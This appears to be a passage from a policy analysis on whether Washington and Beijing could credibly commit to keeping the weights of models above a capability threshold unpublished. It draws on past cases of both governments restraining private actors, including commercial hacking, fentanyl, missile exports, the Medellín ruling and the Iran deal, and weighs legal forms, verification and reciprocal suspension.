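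For the next one or two releases, a Chinese promise would be easier to believe than an American one, provided the leadership had publicly committed itself and still saw a benefit in the deal. Over five or ten years, an American statute would be more reliable, if Congress ever passed one. Both governments' promises are a little easier to believe because models age quickly. Publishing a model would be a serious breach, but within a year that model would no longer be near the frontier, and both governments face a new decision with every large release. Each could therefore watch the other's behaviour and respond, which gives both a reason to protect their reputations.

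Reputation would constrain a government least when it thinks its survival or security is at stake, as North and Weingast describe. If Chinese leaders concluded that American companies were pulling permanently ahead, they might let developers publish everything to win users and undercut American prices, even if that ended the agreement. An American administration confronting China over Taiwan would care equally little whether Beijing saw it as a reliable partner. It would then be hard to tell Putnam's two kinds of failure apart, since a president who no longer wanted to enforce a threshold could let a developer's lawsuit succeed.

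## How have Washington and Beijing kept earlier promises to restrain private actors?

Washington and Beijing have made promises that depended on controlling people outside the government, such as hackers, chemical exporters and arms dealers. China's record on hacking, drugs and missile parts shows what happened when the United States relied on Beijing's power over companies and individuals. The American record is less comparable because foreign governments have seldom asked Washington to restrain its own companies. The closest cases are promises that met opposition from a court, Congress or a new president.

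### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). They also agreed to help investigate malicious activity from their territory and to hold ministerial talks twice a year.

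Xi could give orders to the army's hackers, but many others did not work directly for the state. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It described them as a mix of government units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree.

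FireEye found 262 successful break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reported that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. In June 2016, Reuters's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* reported that private security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

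FireEye gave the promise little credit for the decline, which had begun more than a year earlier. It pointed instead to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 and talk of sanctions just before Xi's visit. But the promise may still have had some effect, because break-ins fell by a little over 40% in the fifteen months to July 2015 and by more than 85% in the next ten. Part of the later fall came before Xi arrived in Washington, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity. FireEye also counts only the break-ins it detects, mostly through its customers, so its figures would also have fallen if hackers had learned to hide better.

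Thirteen of the groups still broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. These intrusions did not prove a breach, because the agreement covered only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage. One group looked through files on navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the NSA, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the past year, Bloomberg reported. He also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. By then the two countries had been raising tariffs on each other for months. Beijing may have made the promise partly to avoid economic punishment, in which case it had less to lose by breaking it once the tariffs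 began. That explanation fits the dates, but nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm it.

### Fentanyl and its ingredients

In December 2018, after Xi met President Trump, China first announced that it would control fentanyl-type drugs as a class, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *China Primer* (2021). Regulators issued the rule in April 2019, and it took effect on 1 May. Liu (2026) explains in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that regulators defined the drugs by chemical structure instead of naming each one. A chemist could therefore no longer escape the rule by slightly altering a banned molecule.

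Direct shipments of fentanyl from China almost ended after the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), China had supplied 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from incoming shipments in 2016 and 2017, and the State Department reported in 2025 that authorities had found almost no fentanyl shipped directly from China since the rule. Beijing kept this promise more completely than any other Chinese promise in this section.

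The trade then moved to Mexico, where criminal groups make the drug from precursor chemicals bought largely in China. Many precursors also have ordinary industrial uses, and a US commission concluded in 2022 that China's chemical industry had outgrown the government's ability to regulate it. Beijing has mostly controlled precursors by naming them one at a time, so sellers can switch to a chemical that is not yet listed. The State Department calls China's enforcement "uneven and opaque", but Chinese police sometimes act. Liu reports that after American prosecutors indicted a company called Hubei Aoks in 2024, China told them it had made arrests and dissolved the firm.

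China's cooperation on drug precursors has followed the state of its relations with Washington. Beijing suspended counternarcotics talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed them after Xi met President Biden in November 2023. In November 2025, soon after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China required permits to export 13 precursors to North America. It added three in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, and two more in September, days before the leaders met again, according to the Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) notes that shipments of the 18 chemicals to most other countries need no such permit. So a trader could try sending them through a third country, as antimony dealers apparently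 did.

American deaths involving synthetic opioids fell from 72,776 in 2023 to about 37,400 in 2025. Researchers argued in *Science* in 2026 that the fentanyl supply had been disrupted, possibly by Chinese controls on precursors. Liu thinks this explanation is plausible but unproven, because treatment, wider access to the overdose drug naloxone and changes among the cartels could also have cut deaths. She would judge Beijing by licence refusals, seizures and prosecutions instead of new listings, but Beijing publishes little about any of the three. Chinese officials reply that American demand is the real problem and that tariffs have damaged cooperation.

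The 2019 rule stayed in force even while the talks were suspended, perhaps because Beijing gave up so little by keeping it. China reported exporting less than ten kilograms of fentanyl medicines in 2023. Restricting precursors burdens legitimate companies more, and restricting open weights would also mean giving up something Beijing values. However, China has far fewer developers near a release threshold than it has chemical sellers, so it can probably monitor them better than its trouble with precursors suggests.

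### The missile assurances

In 1991 and 1992 China promised Washington that it would follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines meant to stop the spread of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Washington imposed sanctions in 1993 over Chinese shipments of missile equipment to Pakistan and lifted them after China repeated the promise in October 1994.

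Even the US government was unclear about what China had accepted. The State Department argued that China had agreed to the guidelines but not to the annex listing the controlled items, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Yet the department also described the regime as a common policy applied to a common list. If the two governments had not settled which missile parts a rule covered, it would be hard to say that an exporter had broken it.

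In November 2000 the Clinton administration found that Chinese sales of missile parts to Iran and Pakistan required sanctions under American law. It waived the sanctions in return for a new promise, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*. China said it would not help any country develop missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons and would publish a list of controlled exports. Washington also agreed to resume licensing satellite exports to China. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association, for *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, that the test would be Beijing's political will and how it carried out the promise.

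China published the list in August 2002, 21 months later, as officials prepared for a summit that October, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). In September 2001, Washington had imposed sanctions on a Chinese company accused of supplying Pakistan's missile programme, an accusation Beijing denied. The director of central intelligence still called China a "key supplier" of weapons technology, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). In September 2003 the State Department punished NORINCO, a big state-owned arms company, over missile exports.

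Weak control is a less convincing explanation in NORINCO's case, because Beijing appoints the leaders of its state-owned arms companies and should find them easier to restrain than a small chemical dealer. Beijing also had lasting reasons to arm Pakistan, a close partner and India's rival. But these companies sold abroad to make money too, and before 2002 officials had no published list of controlled missile items to enforce. American officials therefore could not easily tell whether Beijing had approved a particular sale, ignored it or missed it.

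### A judgment that Texas ignored

The clearest American failure happened even though the president tried to comply. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations gives arrested foreigners the right to be told that they may contact their consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, ruled that the United States had violated this right in the cases of 51 Mexicans sentenced to death, and that American courts had to review those cases. In 2005 President George W. Bush instructed state courts to carry out the ruling.

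Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who had been convicted of taking part in the murder of two teenage girls. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the state. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the treaties behind the international ruling did not automatically become domestic law and that the president could not make them so on his own. Congress would have to pass a statute. The dissenting justices thought the treaty obligation already bound Texas. Congress passed no such statute, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

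Texas is a state, but Roberts's reasoning would also help a start-up. A president could not stop an upload merely by citing a promise to Beijing. He would need a power that Congress had already granted, such as export control, and would then face the legal obstacles to using it on published weights. If he lost in court, the result would be what Putnam calls involuntary defection.

### Agreements without a vote in the Senate

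North Korea agreed in October 1994 to freeze the reactors that could supply plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised to arrange two safer power reactors by about 2003, supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until they were ready, and reduce barriers to trade and finance within three months. The Clinton administration made this a political agreement instead of a treaty, so the Senate did not have to approve it. But Congress had to approve money for the fuel every year, and Republicans won both houses less than three weeks after the signing.

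Many Republicans saw the deal as a reward for blackmail. Congress attached conditions to the money, and fuel shipments often arrived late. Clinton lifted only a few trade restrictions at first, and most of the restrictions that kept American companies out of North Korea lasted until 2000. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002. The freeze on plutonium held for eight years. In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the agreement collapsed that winter. Each government blamed the other. North Korea's secret work makes it impossible to say whether American delays alone would have ended the deal.

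The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran depended more directly on what companies were allowed to do. Iran limited its nuclear work, while Washington lifted sanctions that had kept foreign companies away and agreed to allow sales of passenger aircraft. President Obama did not submit this agreement to the Senate as a treaty either. Before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel it "with the stroke of a pen".

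Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. His administration cancelled Boeing's permission to sell airliners to Iran. The French oil company Total gave up an Iranian gas project, even though the European Union had told companies to disregard the American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019.

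Neither a court nor Congress forced Trump to leave the deal. He used sanctions law to end his predecessor's promise, and that law gave Washington far more control over a French oil company than it has over an American developer who wants to release model weights.

### The truce over blacklisted companies' affiliates

On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm at least half owned by them. China announced broad controls on rare earths the following week. After Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of October, both governments suspended their measures for a year. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters* (2025), welcomed the American step and said the two sides would keep discussing what should follow.

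Washington kept the rule suspended for the full year. In September 2026, when the two countries also announced an AI dialogue, they agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). BIS published its extension on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension. The same day, China said it would keep its export controls on 16 American entities suspended for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

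The American promise has almost no legal weight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the delay and does not mention China. BIS could reinstate the Affiliates Rule without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). If BIS does nothing, the rule returns unchanged when the suspension ends, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

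American officials could keep this promise by not applying a rule, and no American company had a reason to resist. To enforce a release threshold, they would have to restrain companies that wanted to publish. Chinese officials may also have noticed how narrow the truce was. Ten days after extending the suspension, BIS began requiring licences for data centres that give Chinese-owned companies large amounts of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The affiliates rule remained suspended, but Washington had tightened other controls on many of the same companies.

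### Interest, and where the promises broke

Most of these promises held best while the government making them still wanted something in return. Beijing published missile controls before one summit and added controls on drug precursors around others. The truce over affiliates has lasted while China can threaten American supplies of rare earths and Washington can threaten Chinese access to technology. The 2019 fentanyl rule fits this pattern less well because it survived years of bad relations, but Beijing gave up little by keeping it.

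China's failures came from sellers whom officials did not catch and from leaders who may not have wanted to comply, and Washington had trouble telling which was responsible. American failures were easier to trace, because Mexico could read the Supreme Court's opinion and the senators had warned Iran in their letter three years before Trump withdrew. But knowing the cause did not help Mexico or Iran enforce the promises.

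Even China's successes would look worse if the same success rates applied to a ban on releasing dangerous models. A 90% fall in break-ins protects many companies, and stopping most drug parcels can save lives, but if Beijing held back nine dangerous models and let a tenth through, anyone could download the tenth.

Seven cases, chosen because they are well known, can't show how often either government keeps its promises. Disputes attract more attention than quiet compliance, and most of the figures on China come from American companies and agencies. "Interest" is hard to test as an explanation, since anyone can decide after a breach that the government had lost interest. The summit dates are firmer evidence because outsiders can check them, but American pressure could explain them just as well. Mexico, North Korea and Iran had much less power to hurt the United States than China has, so Washington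 might treat a promise to Beijing more carefully.

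## What would make a release-threshold promise believable in each capital?

A promise from Washington or Beijing to keep weights above a release threshold unpublished is believable if the government has the authority to stop a release, wants to keep stopping releases, and would lose something by backing out. Neither could hide a breach, because an open release is visible to everyone. In late 2026 Washington's main weakness is its authority to stop releases, so Chinese officials should ask to see an American law. Beijing's main weakness is its will to stop them, so American officials should ask to see a Chinese release stopped.

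### Five ways for Washington to promise

An American president could make the promise in several legal forms, which differ mainly in who else has to agree.

| Form | Who must agree | Could it stop an upload? | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Probably only if Congress also passed a law to carry it out | Withdraw, probably without asking the Senate |
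| Statute | Both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate | Yes, within the limits of the First Amendment | Persuade Congress to repeal it, or neglect to enforce it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The same as a statute | Yes, if the approving law includes a licence rule | Withdraw from the agreement, though the law would remain |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Only through powers the president already has | Withdraw at will |
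| Political pledge | The president | Only through powers the president already has | Drop it, without breaking international law |

Presidents can leave even a treaty fairly easily, though it sounds like the most solid of these. In December 1978 President Carter gave a year's notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, as part of recognising Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter needed the Senate's consent. Chinese officials gained from that episode and presumably remember it.

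A treaty also cannot override the First Amendment. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. Under an executive agreement with Britain, an American military court tried her without a jury and convicted her. In Reid v. Covert (1957), the Supreme Court ruled for her by six votes to two. Justice Hugo Black wrote for four of the six that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits. The other two ruled for her on narrower grounds, but the Court has since treated Black's rule as settled.

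In Boos v. Barry (1988), the Supreme Court applied to speech the rule that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Congress had banned signs near embassies in the District of Columbia if they would bring the foreign government into disrepute, and officials defended the ban partly by citing a treaty duty to protect embassies' dignity. The Court struck down the ban. If a judge found that a licence rule for weights violated the First Amendment, a treaty with China would not make the rule constitutional.

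American negotiators usually try to deal with this problem in advance. When the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, the Senate attached a reservation that the covenant's ban on war propaganda would not restrict free speech. A treaty on model weights would probably carry a similar reservation, which Beijing could read as a built-in excuse for not complying.

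An agreement could still indirectly help the U.S. government in court, because an American ban is easier to defend while Beijing holds its own developers back. A Chinese breach would weaken the legal case for the ban as well as the agreement.

### What a statute would add

Today a president could promise Beijing only that his officials will ask developers to wait and, if a developer refuses, send a letter that a court may overturn. A statute with the narrow licence rule described earlier would let him promise that no American company may lawfully publish a model's weights until federal testers have examined it, and that the testers will ask a judge to block the release of any model that crosses the threshold.

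He still couldn't promise how the judge would rule. The agreement would therefore have to commit each government to test models and try to block the dangerous ones. It would also have to specify what the other side may do if a court allows a dangerous model to be released.

Congress could also make it harder for a president to back out of the promise. The law could require officials to seek an order whenever a model crosses the threshold, allow no general national-interest waiver, and require them to report every exception to Congress. It could also make the American rule conditional on the president certifying that China was enforcing its own.

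Congress set a condition of this kind for the 1985 agreement on civil nuclear cooperation with China. It required presidential certifications about Chinese nuclear exports before American companies could supply reactors, and no president made them until Bill Clinton in January 1998. The case shows that such conditions have force, though Beijing waited more than twelve years for the cooperation it had been promised.

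For Beijing, the most convincing American offer would combine a licensing statute with an agreement that Congress approves, as both houses approved a five-year limit on missile launchers with the Soviet Union in 1972. The most likely offer is a pledge or a sole executive agreement, because a president can prepare either for a summit in weeks.

### What Beijing could offer

Xi could commit China to a threshold in a leaders' statement, which would matter a great deal inside the country because ministries and companies tend to follow the top leadership. Foreigners would have more trouble relying on it because each capital publishes its own account of what the leaders said.

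According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The two governments' versions of a deal had also differed a year earlier. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" export controls on rare earths, while Beijing had suspended its newest controls for one year.

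A leaders' statement on weights would be believable only if both governments published the same sentence with the same threshold.

An entry in the technology export catalogue would be more precise. Companies could read it, violating it could bring criminal charges, and the ministries would have to publish a notice to remove it. But the October draft would automatically license open releases, so as written it would not block them.

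The commerce ministry has also said, in answers reprinted by IT之家, that it will adjust the list as technology develops and remove items that are no longer advanced. Any sensible threshold has to move, because a model that is dangerous one year soon becomes ordinary. But the ministry could use the same power to abandon the promise by declaring that two-trillion-parameter models are no longer advanced. Washington would want a right to be consulted before the ministry made such a change.

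The strongest Chinese promise would replace the automatic licence with a real review of models above the threshold. The ministry would have to:

- take open-sourcing such models off the list of cases that qualify for an automatic licence;
- write a procedure for releases that have no foreign buyer or contract;
- give experts time to test the model, and publish the grounds for refusing it;
- state that weights count as public only if the developer published them lawfully.

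These changes would be a burden for Beijing, because they would delay its best-known companies and worry their foreign users. They would also give some officials a reason to care about the promise, since whoever signed a licence for a model that later shut down a Chinese hospital would have to explain the decision.

A formal treaty would do less to make a promise believable in China than in the United States, because Chinese courts would not hold the leadership to it. China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law also bars carrying out treaties in ways that harm the country's sovereignty, national security or public interests, and the leadership decides what counts as harm.

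### What outsiders could check

Once Beijing published the final catalogue and the rules for automatic licences, foreigners could check whether open-sourcing was still on the automatic list. If it was, they would know that the promise was empty. Because published rules show only what officials may do, the American side would also want to see Beijing refuse a licence.

Beijing could publish the number of licences it refuses each year, but it could easily invent the figure, which would not show whether any refused model was important. Naming the companies it refused would be more convincing. The clearest sign would be if a laboratory that normally publishes its best weights announced a release date and then said publicly that the ministry had refused permission.

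A release that never comes would prove much less, particularly in 2027, because Beijing could claim credit for a delay that Washington had caused. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later because of new American limits on rented computing power. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

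China's draft leaves hosted models outside the export controls, so American testers could still use a new Chinese flagship through its interface and measure whether it crossed the agreed threshold. If it did, and the company released the weights of a smaller model in the same family but not the flagship's, that would be stronger evidence that the threshold had worked, though not proof. Alibaba already does this, apparently for commercial reasons, so the evidence would be strongest from a company such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, which is known for open flagships.

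Beijing would have the same difficulty judging American compliance. Chinese officials would get evidence only when an American company tried to publish a model above the threshold and the government took it to court, and years could pass before that happened.

### What each side would give up

Applying the same threshold to both countries would mostly restrict Chinese developers, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. Suppose the two governments forbade publishing the weights of any model as capable as the best closed model on the day they signed. By the earlier estimates, Chinese developers would reach that threshold in roughly four to eight months and would have to stop publishing their flagships. The leading American companies could keep selling hosted access and would face less competition from free models.

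Xi would also lose a diplomatic asset. Besides his July speech in Shanghai, he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies at its New Delhi summit, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He could still offer those countries models below the threshold, but probably not the ones they most wanted.

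Washington would give up less at first than Beijing, but it would still be limiting companies that hope to compete with Chinese open models, and some Americans think the government should support that competition. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States will leave the field to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. A president who signed a threshold would also have to drop the position that developers should decide for themselves whether to release their weights.

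Beijing would therefore expect something in return, and its developers need computing power most. The November rule on overseas data centres hurts them badly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Washington could also offer market access. In October US officials ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). An order made on security grounds would be awkward to trade away, however.

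Many people in Washington would object to offering computing power in exchange for a release threshold. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people there how far ahead of China the United States would have to be to accept limits on its own progress. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes that the answer depends more on fear of losing a race than on measured capability. A release threshold should be easier for them to accept than a slowdown, since American companies could keep building stronger models and would only have to withhold the weights. But offering chips or data-centre access in return would shrink the lead those people want to widen.

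The two governments could give up less by agreeing on a delay instead of a ban. A developer might offer a model above the threshold as a hosted service for, say, six months before publishing its weights. China would keep most of the prestige and the foreign users, defenders would get time to fix their software, and an American judge would probably find a fixed delay easier to uphold than an indefinite ban. A delay would do little about lasting dangers such as help with biological weapons, which would need a permanent limit.

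### Suspending and renewing

Each government needs to be able to punish a breach on its own. Both already can, because the trade truce lasts only while both keep renewing it.

The truce has survived a good deal of friction. In November, China's commerce ministry said the new American chip curbs violated the two leaders' understandings. But on 24 November it extended its own pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, days before the pause was due to end. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing recognised American agencies have "different practices" and was being patient, but had many options.

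Beijing could suspend the automatic licence for open-sourcing models above the threshold, and Washington could suspend part of its data-centre rule for the same period. American officials already have a way to do this. According to VOA, some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case. If the weights of a Chinese flagship model appeared online, the department could refuse the next batch of applications. If an American company published its model's weights, Beijing could return to automatic licences the same day.

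This arrangement would suit two governments that don't trust each other's explanations, because neither would have to prove that a breach was deliberate. Washington would react the same way to a leak, a careless ministry or a change of policy in Beijing. Chinese developers that rent foreign computing power would also have a reason to want the promise kept, and to want it enforced against any rival tempted to publish its weights.

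Linking weights to chips would work less well than the minerals truce in one important way, because neither side can withdraw published weights, while a government that stops exporting gallium can start again. Beijing might therefore be tempted to allow one very strong release just before a suspension expired, when it had little left to lose. Longer, overlapping terms would reduce the temptation by keeping some American concession always in force. The link would also expose the promise to disputes unrelated to AI safety, such as one over Taiwan.

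### Where the AI dialogue stands

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start official talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement, but the White House made no formal announcement at the time (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents, in talks that did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later, at the Washington summit, the two presidents agreed to the alert channel. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

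EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content or timing.

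Neither government has publicly put open weights on the agenda. The closest American statement came on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could cover open models, although American officials have exempted them from their own testing programme. The closest Chinese statement came in October, when the commerce ministry said in published answers that China wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control. One of the ministry's stated worries, which Washington shares, is that non-state actors could get hold of automated attack tools.

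In July all 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), including the United States and China, also endorsed a sentence backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The sentence is vague enough that Beijing could cite it for or against a threshold.

Chinese analysts have been more specific than Chinese officials. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing has not yet stated a clear agenda, so Washington is left to set most of it. She suggests starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists, and sees room for agreement on testing before deployment and on responsible release. She also asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology curbs just before a meeting.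 The Commerce Department issued its data-centre rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

American officials tend to talk about staying ahead. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. Trump told the APEC leaders on 19 November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", then announced the guardrails the next day. These positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a private deal with Xi. He has also replaced Sean Cairncross, who defended open models last summer as cyber director, so the White House's view of them may be changing.

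Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a promise on weights would have to last longer than that. The two expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they have to decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January.
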